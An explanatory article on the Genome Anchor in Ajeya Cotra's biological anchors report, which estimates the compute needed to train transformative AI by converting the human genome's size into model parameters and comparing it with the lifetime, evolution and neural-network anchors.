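# The genome anchor: estimating AI training compute from the size of the human genome

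## The biological anchors forecast and its estimates from evolution and from a lifetime

The genome anchor is an estimate of how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI able to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It is one of six estimates in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) that are based on comparisons with living things. Ajeya Cotra wrote the report, a draft dated July 2020, at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on risks from AI. Open Philanthropy's spending plans depended on whether transformative AI might plausibly arrive within ten or twenty years.

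Before Cotra's report, Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg had all predicted human-level AI for roughly the time when computers would match the brain's number of operations per second. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that this would happen in 2010, then changed the date to 2040 in 1999. Kurzweil and Legg, in about 2000, each expected it in the late 2020s. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), an interview about her report, Cotra said that such forecasts had underestimated the computation needed to find the right program, without which a computer fast enough to run a brain is no use. Most of her work on the anchors is an attempt to estimate how much computation that search would take.

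### The two halves of the forecast

Cotra split the forecast into two questions: how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020, and when an AI project could afford that much. She defined a transformative model as a single trained model whose many copies, put to work across the economy, would make growth about ten times faster, doubling output every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. She chose a single model because one can estimate its cost. She told Filan that transformative AI might come sooner, from a collection of specialised systems, or later, if suitable data and training environments ran short.

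The second half is mostly extrapolation. In a 2022 visual guide to the report, the research institute Epoch AI lists the trends: computing prices halve about every two and a half years, algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, and spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. Cotra (2022) recalled in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* that these trends, combined with the training estimates, gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050.

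That date now looks too late. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, which Cotra expected to run at about 30% a year but which ran at about 200%. Including growth in computing power, the forecast assumed AI would improve 3.6-fold each year, but it improved 10.7-fold. These growth rates belong to the second half of the forecast and the Genome Anchor belongs entirely to the first, so the missed date is not in itself evidence against the anchor. The anchor is hard to check, however, because it assumes the methods of 2020, which nobody uses to train large models any more.

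### FLOP, parameters and subjective seconds

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 1e23 FLOPs (a 1 followed by 23 zeros), according to Astral Codex Ten. The quantities in this field are so uncertain that people estimate them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and treat a factor of two as minor.

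A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training usually starts them at random values. The network takes an example and produces an answer, and the training procedure measures the error. It then calculates the gradient, a list of slopes showing whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the error, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary for lay readers, gives the example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs from a million labelled photographs. Training a bigger network takes more compute because it does more arithmetic on each example and generally needs more examples.

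Machines and people also process data at different speeds, so the ordinary second is a poor unit for comparing them. Cotra instead uses the subjective second, the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. In her example, which Epoch AI repeats, a person reads three or four words per second. A language model that performs a thousand times as many FLOP per second as a brain, but reads three or four thousand words per second, therefore does about as much computation per subjective second as a human reader.

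All six anchors rely on some conversion between nerve cells and arithmetic. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, had studied the question at length, and her central figure for the human brain is 1e15 FLOP per second. Her argument to Filan starts from the brain's roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. The cells themselves might do something complicated, but there are about a thousand times fewer of them, so each would have to do a thousand times as much as a synapse to change the total significantly. Some people find this far too simple and suspect that the brain does a great deal of computation that the estimate misses. Cotra allows for an error of a couple of orders of magnitude.

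She assumes the model uses 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times the brain's rate, because she reasons that human designs still tend to fall short of nature's. A camera, for example, captures less detail than an eye and takes more energy to make.

### The Evolution Anchor

If engineers can do no better than natural selection did, training a transformative model should take about as much computation as all nervous systems performed between the first neurons and modern humans. Cotra estimates this total from three factors.

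The first is how long nervous systems have existed. Nearly all animals have neurons, so nervous systems probably appeared around when animals split from other organisms with complex cells, some 600 million years ago. That is a little under 2e16 seconds, which she rounds to 1e16.

The other two factors are the number of animals alive at any moment and the computation each one performs, and here the worms matter more than the apes. Nematodes, tiny roundworms, number somewhere between 1e20 and 1e22. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so Cotra credits each worm with 1e4 FLOP per second. Taking 1e21 worms, that makes 1e25 FLOP per second for nematodes as a group. Seven billion humans at 1e15 each come to 7e24, slightly less. Humans have been this numerous only for an instant of evolutionary time, though, whereas animals with tiny nervous systems have probably kept up their numbers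 throughout. Cotra therefore treats the average ancestor as something like a nematode:

1e16 seconds × 1e21 individuals × 1e4 FLOP per second each = 1e41 FLOP

Cotra spent less time on the evolution hypothesis than on any other and left out corrections in both directions. Evolution searched inefficiently, because ecological niches set population sizes regardless of computation and luck often decided which animals survived. An engineer could presumably use smaller populations and test them with less noise, which would lower the estimate. However, the count leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and a proper simulation of the simplest early animals might need more computation for their DNA than for their nerves. Cotra assumed these corrections offset each other and kept the median at 1e41 FLOP.

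*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects objections that others had raised. Several concern the environment in which animals evolved, which a rerun of evolution would also have to simulate. The compute this adds depends greatly on the detail required. Nuño Sempere's estimates start at 5e27 FLOP and reach 4e29 or more, which would be negligible next to 1e41, while a simulation of the whole Earth at the level of molecules would take 1e60. Ege Erdil instead took the total energy that the Earth has received from the Sun and converted it into computation at the greatest efficiency that physics allows, which gives 1e45.

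Ahuja and Schmidt thought that rate far too generous and substituted the efficiency of the human body or of the human brain, which gave ceilings of 2e40 and 6e40 FLOP. If they are right, Cotra's number exceeds what all the sunlight could have powered, but by less than one order of magnitude. That is close agreement for this subject, although both calculations use the same conversion from brains to FLOP, so an error in it would affect both.

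Cotra makes a more telling comparison with AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that learned the strategy game StarCraft. AlphaStar took about 1e23 FLOP to train, and she estimates that evolution used that much in a small fraction of a second. If engineers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Machine learning seems to need much less compute than evolution, at least for some skills, and Cotra gives about a 90% chance that 1e41 FLOP or less would be enough.

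### The Lifetime Anchor

The lowest estimate assumes that engineers can train a model as efficiently as a growing child learns. Cotra allows about a billion seconds, or 32 years, for a person to get from infancy to peak productivity. At 1e15 FLOP per second, the brain performs 1e24 FLOP in that time, only ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar.

She first multiplies 1e24 by about a thousand, to 1e27, for several reasons. Existing models already needed far more experience than a person gets: GPT-3 read the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes of text, and AlphaStar played for about 10,000 lifetimes. Babies also start with advantages, such as some grasp of faces, solid objects and perhaps the structure of language, which a machine would have to acquire or its designers would have to build in.

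Another argument compares technology with nature. Human artefacts tend to use one to three orders of magnitude more energy to run than their natural counterparts, but cost three to five orders of magnitude more to make. The brain's rate of computation resembles energy use, while a lifetime of learning looks more like a manufacturing cost and so calls for the larger correction. Finally, in the approach that Cotra trusts more, a model ten times larger than the brain also needs nearly ten times as much training data, so training it takes about a hundred times as much computation. These arguments don't single out a factor of a thousand, and Cotra calls the choice somewhat arbitrary.

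The second adjustment raises the Lifetime Anchor's median from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP by removing probability from low amounts of computation. Cotra's estimates are probability distributions, and this one gave considerable weight to amounts that companies could already buy. AlphaStar's training cost around $1 million. If spending a few times that much had been enough to train a transformative model, some company would probably have done so already, or at least made a great deal of money while trying. Cotra therefore set the probability of amounts below 1e23 FLOP to zero, left probabilities above 1e27 FLOP unchanged, and reduced those in between, with smaller reductions for larger amounts. This removed about 30% of the Lifetime Anchor's probability and less than 5% of the Genome Anchor's.

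Later events support at least the first adjustment. Epoch AI cites a figure of about 2.5e24 FLOP for the training of Google's language model PaLM. That is more than double the unadjusted estimate for a human lifetime, and no economic upheaval followed.

The two outer estimates differ by thirteen orders of magnitude, mostly because they count different things. A child can learn with little computation partly because evolution had already produced a brain that learns well. The Lifetime Anchor leaves out the computation that went into producing that brain, except for a rough allowance within the factor of a thousand. The Evolution Anchor includes all of it, even the computation done by worms and other animals that contributed nothing to the result.

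### The six anchors side by side

Cotra put most of her weight on three Neural Network anchors, which rely less on biology. They start from the brain's rate of computation, adjusted to 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. A network of the present type running at that rate would have about 3e14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain. The three anchors differ in the effective horizon length, which is how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. This might be a second for guessing the next word of a text, but months or years for a skill such as learning a new profession, in which case each example takes correspondingly more computation. Cotra's short horizon runs up to about 17 minutes, her medium horizon from there to about a week and a half, and her long horizon has a median of roughly a year. She considered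 this length the largest uncertainty in the Neural Network estimates.

The Genome Anchor keeps the same rate of computation and a long horizon, but gives the model only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Its median estimate of training compute is about 3e33 FLOP.

| Anchor | Quantity borrowed from biology | Median training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation of one brain from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
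| Neural Network, short horizon | The brain's computation per second | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | The brain's computation per second and the genome's size in bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural Network, medium horizon | The brain's computation per second | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural Network, long horizon | The brain's computation per second, with feedback about as slow as an animal generation | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

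The remaining 10% covers the possibility that training would take more compute than any of the anchors predicts. These figures are Cotra's own. The guide from Epoch AI swaps the weights of the short and long horizons, giving them 15% and 20% respectively, and puts the genome median at 1e33.

Cotra told Filan that her combined answer covers about 22 orders of magnitude, so the medians leave out a lot of spread. The forecast date is also less sensitive to the choice of anchors than the table might suggest. Astral Codex Ten observes that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change it. The Genome Anchor therefore has little influence on the headline result, and any interest it has is in the idea behind it.

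The genome anchor's estimate falls between those from a lifetime and from evolution, but it is not their average. For numbers this far apart, the natural average is the geometric mean, which averages the exponents. Here the exponents are 28 and 41, so the mean is 10 to the power 34.5, or about 3e34. The medium-horizon anchor's estimate happens to be about the same. The genome estimate is about one order of magnitude lower, or one and a half if one uses the rounder 1e33. Compared with the raw quantities, 3e33 FLOP is about three billion human lifetimes of brain activity and about one thirty-millionth of the computation evolution used.

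Cotra's calculation for the genome anchor starts from the number of parameters in the model. It does not average or otherwise use the totals from the evolution and lifetime anchors, which lie on either side of the genome estimate. Those two anchors make no assumption about the size of the model.

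## How the size of the human genome becomes a number of parameters

The human genome holds about 750 million bytes of information, and Cotra assumes one parameter per byte, which gives about 750 million parameters. That is about 400,000 times fewer than the 3e14 parameters of the Neural Network anchors, and about half as many as in the largest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

She uses DNA because evolution searched among genomes, which are compact, rather than directly among all possible large brains. Each genome guided the growth of a much larger brain. If engineers found an equally compact way to describe a large model, they would have far fewer numbers to adjust in training.

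### From base pairs to bytes

DNA is shaped like a twisted ladder, and each rung is a pair of chemical units called bases. There are four bases: A, C, G and T. A always pairs with T, and C with G, so the base on one side of a rung determines the base on the other, and a base pair has only four possible forms. It takes two bits, or binary digits, to pick one of four possibilities, and a byte is eight bits:

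3.1e9 base pairs × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 7.75e8 bytes

Cotra's figure is 7.5e8 bytes, which corresponds to 3 billion base pairs. She took it from Wikipedia and thought it was fairly certain. The textbook chapter *A genome owner's starter pack* (Pritchard, 2023) gives 3.1 billion base pairs in one place and 3.3 billion in another. The larger number would make 8.25e8 bytes, but these differences are far too small to matter here.

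The count covers one copy of the genome. Nearly every cell has two, one from each parent, and Pritchard puts the pair at about 1.5 gigabytes, but the copies are almost identical, so the second adds little information. Two bits per base pair is a maximum, because human DNA is full of repeated sequences and a compression program could store it in less space.

The step from bytes to parameters is much less rigorous, and Cotra gives no separate argument for it in her discussion of the anchor. She centred her estimate on 7.5e8 parameters for simplicity and allowed an error of about three orders of magnitude either way, giving a range from 750,000 to 750 billion parameters. In a footnote, she adds that a more careful accounting would consider how human designs compare with the genome, and what fraction of the genome bears on the relevant features of brain development.

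Length is a crude measure of what a genome specifies. Cotra cites a reference work on mouse genetics for the claim that all placental mammals have genomes of essentially the same size. The same conversion would therefore also give a mouse 7.5e8 parameters, and whatever makes a human more capable than a mouse must lie in the content of the DNA.

### How much of the genome does anything

Estimates of how much human DNA is functional range from a few per cent to most of it, largely because researchers define function differently. The ENCODE consortium reported in 2012 that about 80% was functional, counting any DNA that showed biochemical activity in at least one of its tests.

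Rands and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, object that this definition makes the answer depend on which experiments the consortium ran and which statistical thresholds it chose. The definition also includes DNA merely because cells copy it into RNA, the intermediate step in making a protein. Cells copy a great deal of DNA in long sections called introns, then cut those sections out of the RNA and discard them.

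Rands and colleagues looked for traces of natural selection instead. Mutations sometimes insert or delete a few bases. In DNA that does nothing, these changes accumulate more or less at random, so the distances between neighbouring changes follow a predictable distribution. When the team aligned the genomes of pairs of mammals, they found many more long stretches without insertions or deletions than that distribution predicts. They used the excess to estimate how much DNA does something important enough for selection to have removed such changes.

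Closely related species shared more of this DNA than distant ones, which implies that stretches of DNA gain and lose functions as species evolve. Rands and colleagues extrapolated to the present and estimated that 8.2% of the human genome is functional, with a range of 7.1% to 9.2%. Only 2.2% has stayed under selection in both humans and mice since their lineages split. The extrapolation assumes that the total amount of functional DNA has remained constant, an assumption they acknowledge has no formal justification. Similar earlier studies had given estimates from 3% to 15%.

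*Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) describes the principle as survivorship bias: bases that matter to a species persist, while the rest mutate over tens or hundreds of millions of years. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* (2023) compares 240 mammal species, many more than earlier work, and scores each of 2.85 billion human bases. A companion study estimated that about 13% of the genome is under some degree of selection against change. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint* used a stricter test, which only 3.5% of bases passed.

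For the genome anchor, selection is a better guide to which DNA to count than biochemical activity. If a stretch of DNA can change without affecting survival or reproduction, evolution never had to find the right sequence for it, and neither would engineers imitating evolution. Counting only 8.2% of the genome leaves about 64 million bytes. This reduces the number of parameters twelvefold but the training compute estimate by a factor of only about 7, because data needs grow as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. With 13% of the genome, the estimate falls by a factor of 5, and with 3.5%, by a factor of about 15.

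Even 64 million bytes is probably too high, because functional DNA is itself redundant. In the parts that encode proteins, each group of three bases specifies an amino acid, a building block of proteins, or marks the end of the protein. Three bases can hold six bits, but specifying one of 20 amino acids or a stop signal takes at most 4.4.

### How much of it concerns the brain

Cotra leaves open the brain's share of the genome, which is hard even to define because genes don't divide neatly among organs. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, point out that an embryo reuses the same proteins in many places and in different combinations, so one can't assign each protein to a particular tissue. Many genetic variants also affect several traits.

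Brain cells also depend on DNA that every cell needs, such as the genes for extracting energy from food. A computer has no use for most of what these genes do, so anyone estimating the brain's share would have to decide which of them to leave out.

The share of functional DNA that concerns the brain's organisation could affect the training estimate about as much as the functional fraction does. The estimate would fall by a further factor of 2.4 if that share were a third, or by a further factor of 6 if it were only a tenth.

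### How much information a parameter holds

Developers usually store each parameter as a 16-bit or 32-bit number, which takes up two or four bytes, so 750 million bytes would hold only about 375 million or 190 million parameters. But most of the digits in each number carry little information about what a network has learnt, so file size is a poor basis for comparing a genome with a network.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the information directly. They trained small GPT-type language models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on strings of random symbols. Each string had 64 symbols drawn from a set of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. The strings had no general pattern to learn, so a model could predict them only by memorising them.

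The better a model predicts a string, the fewer bits are needed to encode it using the model, and the number of bits saved measures how much the model has memorised. Morris and colleagues trained models on larger and larger sets of strings until the total saving levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. When they switched from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers, the average rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so the 16 extra bits per parameter stored almost nothing. The true capacity may be somewhat higher, because training does not always find the best parameter values.

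At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network would need about 1.7 billion parameters to memorise the human genome. That is 2.2 times Cotra's number, and it raises the training estimate by a factor of 1.9.

Other experiments give different capacities. Morris and colleagues note that Allen-Zhu and Li earlier found about 2 bits per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the two results as a range of 2 to 4. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels in a different family of small models and finds only about 0.8 bits, which would raise the training estimate about sixfold. Because the figure varies this much with the set-up, it can't be a fixed conversion rate between DNA and parameters. It also measures storage, whereas the genome anchor depends on how many numbers training has to adjust.

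The table shows the effect of each correction on the central estimate of 3e33 FLOP.

| Assumption | Parameters | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole genome, one parameter per byte (Cotra) | 7.5e8 | 3e33 |
| 13% functional, one parameter per byte | 1e8 | 6e32 |
| 8.2% functional, one parameter per byte | 6e7 | 4e32 |
| Whole genome, 3.6 bits per parameter | 1.7e9 | 6e33 |
| Whole genome, 0.8 bits per parameter | 7.5e9 | 2e34 |
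| 8.2% functional, 3.6 bits per parameter | 1.4e8 | 8e32 |
| As above, with a tenth of functional DNA for the brain | 1.4e7 | 1e32 |

The two best-supported corrections, for functional DNA and for bits per parameter, partly cancel, and together they lower the estimate by a factor of about 4. All the parameter counts in the table are well inside the range Cotra allowed, so correcting the arithmetic barely changes the anchor. If the anchor is badly wrong, it is more likely because the genome is the wrong thing to count.

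### The cell and the womb

One reason to think 750 million bytes is an undercount is that a genome does nothing by itself. If someone recovered the complete DNA of a small dinosaur, an ostrich probably could not produce a living dinosaur from it, because an ostrich's eggs and hormones suit ostrich DNA. On this view, the genome is only part of the code for an organism, and the cell and the womb hold the rest.

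The same kind of womb can produce every variety of human being, but this is only weak evidence that nearly all the information needed to build a human is in DNA. It suggests at most that people's inherited differences come from their DNA. Most of what it takes to build a human is common to everyone, and that shared information could be in the womb without causing any differences between people.

A plan of the brain would include facts such as which region a bundle of nerve fibres should connect to, and which type of cell it should connect with there. The mother's body supplies nutrients and hormones, but it has no obvious way to send thousands of instructions like these. Some very premature babies also grow up neurologically normal, which suggests that the last 10 to 15 weeks in the womb are not essential. This evidence doesn't cover the earlier months, when much of the brain's basic structure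 forms.

The egg is a more plausible source of information missing from the DNA than the womb is. It contains proteins that read the DNA and chemical packaging that makes only some sections accessible. Mitchell and Cheney agree that development needs all this, but they point out that the previous generation's genome directed its production. Much of this machinery is also not specific to humans. According to Pritchard, nearly all living things use the same code to translate DNA into proteins. So although development needs the egg, the egg need not contain much information about human brains that the DNA lacks.

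Some biologists would put more weight on information outside the genome. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) quotes the biologist Adrian Woolfson, who considers "other layers of extra-genetic information" to be "equally important". The article's examples of influences beyond the genome are diet, environment, the microbes in the body, and culture. Culture and much of the environment reach a child through experience, so in Cotra's scheme they are part of what a model learns from, not a reason to give it more parameters.

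The power of 0.8 also limits how much this objection could change the estimate. If cells and wombs held as much information about the brain as the whole genome does, the training estimate would rise by a factor of only 1.7. To raise it tenfold, the total information from all three sources would have to be about 18 times what the genome holds, and the objection gives no reason to expect that much.

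### The genome as a compressed model

The number of bytes in the genome could still be a poor guide to the number of parameters if DNA does not work like a set of parameters. Mitchell and Cheney, a geneticist and a computer scientist, give the most detailed argument that DNA does work this way. They reject the common description of the genome as a blueprint, because no part of the genome corresponds to a particular part of the body. The genome is also too small to list the body's parts. The human brain has at least 1e14 synapses, and the genome has about 6e9 bits, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per synapse.

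Their alternative comes from a type of neural network called an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image or other input into a layer with few units. Its decoder then rebuilds the input as closely as it can from the values in that layer, which are called latent variables. Because the layer is so small, it comes to represent general features of the inputs rather than every detail. By decoding new combinations of latent variables, the network can produce, say, a picture of a horse that was not among its examples.

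In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, the genome holds the latent variables, and the growing embryo is the decoder. A genome constrains how cells divide, move and specialise rather than describing the finished animal, and physics and chemistry determine the rest. For instance, it need not specify how proteins fold, because their chemistry determines that. This explains how a short code can produce something much larger, which supports the intuition behind the Genome Anchor.

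Mitchell and Cheney also describe something much like a neural network's parameters, or weights. Genes regulate one another through proteins that bind to particular stretches of DNA with varying strength. One can draw this as a network with genes as the nodes and binding strengths as the weights. Mutation and selection adjust these weights over many generations, much as training adjusts those of a neural network.

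This supports reading the genome as a set of weights, with two important qualifications. First, the weights belong to the network that controls how cells grow, not to the brain's network of nerve cells. A model built on the same principle would need a process that expands a small set of parameters into a large network, as the embryo does. Second, an autoencoder's decoder has its own trained weights, often many more than there are latent variables, whereas an embryo builds its decoder as it develops, starting from the contents of the egg. Mitchell and Cheney call this a crucial difference.

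The other qualification is that a weight in this network corresponds to a regulatory connection, not a byte. The strength of each connection depends on a whole sequence of bases in the DNA and on the shape of the protein that binds there. Quanta Magazine reports that the genome has hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, of enhancers, the stretches of DNA where regulating proteins gather. A million enhancers with ten binding sites each would give 1e7 weights and lower the training estimate to about 1e32 FLOP. The ten is a guess, and the count leaves out the proteins' own sequences. Still, the result is close to the lowest row of the table, which started from bytes, so the choice between counting bytes and counting connections probably matters less than whether engineers could build a decoder.

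## How the estimate of training compute is calculated

The number of parameters alone doesn't determine how much computation a model takes to train. That also depends on how fast the model runs, how many examples it needs and how long each example lasts. For the Genome Anchor and the three Neural Network anchors, Cotra combines these in one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the model's speed in FLOP per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. The part in brackets is the number of data points needed to train the model, each a stretch of experience of length H. K and α are constants, with central values of 1,700 and 0.8. Training compute is therefore the model's training time in subjective seconds multiplied by its speed.

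One of her examples is a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. This is a case of meta-learning, which means training a model to become a good learner itself. A person needs some hours to get good at a new game, so she sets H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guesses that the model would have to be bigger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, with 3e9 parameters and a speed of 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. It would need 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 data points, which is 6.5e10:

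1e11 × 3,600 × 6.5e10 = 2e25 FLOP

At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, that would cost about $200 million. Cotra's printed calculation mistakenly shows 1e11, the model's speed, in place of the number of parameters. Her answer requires 3e9 parameters, and the calculation as printed would give 4e26 FLOP and $4 billion.

### Speed and data

F is 1e16 for a transformative model, ten times the brain's rate. Cotra told Filan that the allowance for human designs would have added a couple of orders of magnitude, but she subtracted one because a transformative model needn't do everything a brain does. The right allowance depends on what one measures. For example, solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but cost far more to make.

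F covers only the computation needed to run the model. In ordinary networks, calculating the gradients takes about twice as much computation as running the model, so a full count would be roughly three times as high, which is a small correction for estimates of this kind.

The bracketed part of the formula is a scaling law, a rule for how the data a model needs grows with its size. OpenAI published influential scaling laws for language models in 2020. A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes the method as fixing one quantity, such as the amount of text, then varying the number of parameters and the training time to see how performance changes. Performance followed a power law in each quantity as long as the other quantities did not limit it. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by ten always multiplies the other by the same factor. With an exponent of 0.8, a model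 with ten times as many parameters needs 6.3 times as much data.

Cotra gave α and K each a probability distribution, based on theory and the record of existing models. The theory mostly favours an exponent of 1, meaning that data should grow in proportion to parameters. According to *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, this holds for perceptrons, which are networks with a single layer. For some other kinds of learning, the error from too few parameters shrinks with the square root of their number, and the error from too little data shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so keeping the two errors in balance means increasing parameters and data at the same rate. Researchers dispute whether classical results like these apply to deep networks.

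In OpenAI's experiments, a language model needed about 5,000 × P^0.74 tokens (pieces of words) to avoid overfitting, which is learning the quirks of particular examples instead of general patterns. Cotra's exponent of 0.8 lies between 0.74 and the theoretical value, closer to 0.74. K sets the overall level of the curve, and its value can only be interpreted together with a particular exponent.

### Effective horizon length

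The effective horizon length, H, is how long it takes to judge a small change to the model. Epoch AI suggests that if a model reads a sentence and answers a true-or-false question about it, the horizon might be the length of the sentence.

The horizon can be much shorter than the task. A game of Dota 2, a team battle game, typically lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota system learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes. Its excellent fast combat made up for mediocre strategy, so it didn't have to learn the slower skills thoroughly. Cotra expects something similar for a model that answers customer-service calls. A call lasts several minutes, but much of the training would go into producing sensible English, and the model gets feedback on that from nearly every word.

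In the formula, doubling the horizon doubles the total experience needed. One reason to expect this is that more unrelated events affect the outcome over a longer horizon, so each outcome is weaker evidence about any one change to the model. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* adds that the variance of the gradient estimates rises with the horizon and that reducing it takes proportionally more samples.

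Small-scale experiments have tested the idea. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* introduces a 2023 paper on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The researchers studied Dota 2, a set of simpler video games called Procgen, and a toy task that was built from images of handwritten digits and let them change the horizon directly. In the toy task, a longer horizon mostly changed the multiplier in the relation between compute and the best model size, and left the exponent about the same. This supports treating H as a separate factor, at least in simple cases.

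Finding the right value of H is much harder. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* concludes that the idea may give useful qualitative insights but that making quantitative predictions from it is "quite hard". Measuring the horizon properly would mean trying several ways of training a model on a particular task, which nobody can yet do for a transformative task.

### Why the genome estimate uses an animal generation

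Cotra instead bases the long horizon on how long animals live before they reproduce. She thinks a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, either to take over a wide range of jobs or to do original research. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), needs far more examples than a person does. Researchers have used SGD for decades without dramatically reducing that number, so Cotra doubts that they will soon write a learning algorithm as efficient as a person. She thinks they would more likely have to use meta-learning, which means training a model until it becomes an efficient learner.

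Evolution seems to have improved how animals learn over hundreds of millions of generations. A mutation that helps an animal learn slightly faster may not benefit it until it has spent much of its life learning, and the mutation spreads only if the animal has more surviving offspring. Cotra estimates that generations averaged several months or years over the relevant period. By analogy, it might take that long, in subjective time, to tell which of two nearly identical models is the better learner. She calls this a naive default and thinks the real figure could be much lower.

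The same reasoning explains why there is only one genome estimate. In the Genome Anchor, the parameters correspond to DNA, and a genome can be judged only by the life of the animal that grows from it. Epoch AI points out that this feedback is so sparse that the anchor makes sense only with a long horizon. In the Neural Network anchors, the 3e14 parameters would hold whatever the model learns, including grammar and facts, on which feedback can come within a second. Cotra therefore makes separate estimates for these anchors with short, medium and long horizons.

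Engineers might be able to shorten the horizon even for a skill that takes years to show. Adults reward small children for doing homework and brushing their teeth, although the benefits come much later, and human overseers could reward a model in the same way for steps they expect to be useful. A model could also learn short steps of reasoning and then combine them into long arguments. If such methods worked on a genome-sized model, they would reduce H, and training compute would fall in the same proportion. Cotra thought these methods would need a lot of infrastructure and know-how, and were more likely to bring horizons down to a few minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

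### The genome estimate step by step

With 7.5e8 parameters, the number of data points is:

1,700 × (7.5e8)^0.8 = 2.1e10

Training takes about 29 samples for each parameter. At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, each second of horizon length (H) adds 2.1e26 FLOP to the total, so the estimate depends heavily on H.

| Effective horizon length | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 1e33 |
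| 1 year | 7e33 |
| 5 years | 3e34 |
| 32 years | 2e35 |

In her section on the anchor, Cotra gives H a range of one to 32 subjective years. The distribution is log-uniform, so every doubling within the range is equally likely, and its middle value is about five years. With that horizon, the model would need about 1e11 subjective years of experience, so developers would have to run many copies at once, each much faster than real time.

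Multiplying the central values gives about 3e34 FLOP, but Cotra's reported median is 3e33, a tenth as much. With the same speed and number of parameters, the horizon H would have to be about five months to give 3e33, and just under two months to give the 1e33 that Epoch AI reports. Both horizons are below Cotra's range, and her discussion of the anchor doesn't explain the difference.

Part of the explanation may be that she calculated the medians with a program that combined whole probability distributions. The median of a product can differ from the product of the medians if some of the distributions are lopsided. Her Neural Network medians show the same kind of gap. The product of the central values is about 20 times the reported median for the short horizon, 7 times for the medium and twice for the long.

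Alternatively, she may have used fewer data points. In a rough calculation for a mouse's genome, she allows about one data point per parameter instead of 29. Doing the same for the human genome, with a five-year horizon, gives a total of 1.2e33 FLOP, which is close to Epoch AI's figure, though that could easily be a coincidence.

Taken at face value, the stated assumptions put the Genome Anchor at about 3e34, the same as the reported median for the medium-horizon Neural Network anchor. Using this central estimate wouldn't change the relative effects of different ways of counting the genome, because the number of parameters enters the formula in the same way whatever the horizon.

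### Comparison with the long-horizon network

The long-horizon neural network anchor differs from the genome anchor mainly in its number of parameters, which Cotra derives from how ordinary neural networks use parameters.

In a simple network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per forward pass, which is one run of the network on an input. Some designs use each parameter more often, and Cotra gives a typical range of 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per pass. She then estimates that a model working at human speed would make 0.1 to 10 passes per second. A synapse fires about 0.1 to 2 times per second, people read about four words per second, and reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds would require 4 to 10 passes per second.

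Together, these ranges give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. A model running at 1e16 FLOP per second would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Cotra chose a ratio of about 30, which gives 3e14 parameters. She leaned towards higher ratios because developers would want fewer parameters to reduce the amount of data they need.

| | Genome Anchor | Neural Network, long horizon |
|---|---|---|
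| FLOP per subjective second | 1e16 | 1e16 |
| Parameters | 7.5e8 | 3e14 |
| FLOP per parameter per second | 1e7 | 30 |
| Data points needed | 2e10 | 6e14 |
| Median horizon | 5 years | 1 year |
| Product of central values (FLOP) | 3e34 | 2e38 |
| Reported median (FLOP) | 3e33 | 1e38 |

The ordinary network has 400,000 times as many parameters as the Genome Anchor's model, so it needs about 30,000 times as much data. This difference in data accounts for nearly all of the Genome Anchor's reduction in training compute, since its model takes no less compute to run.

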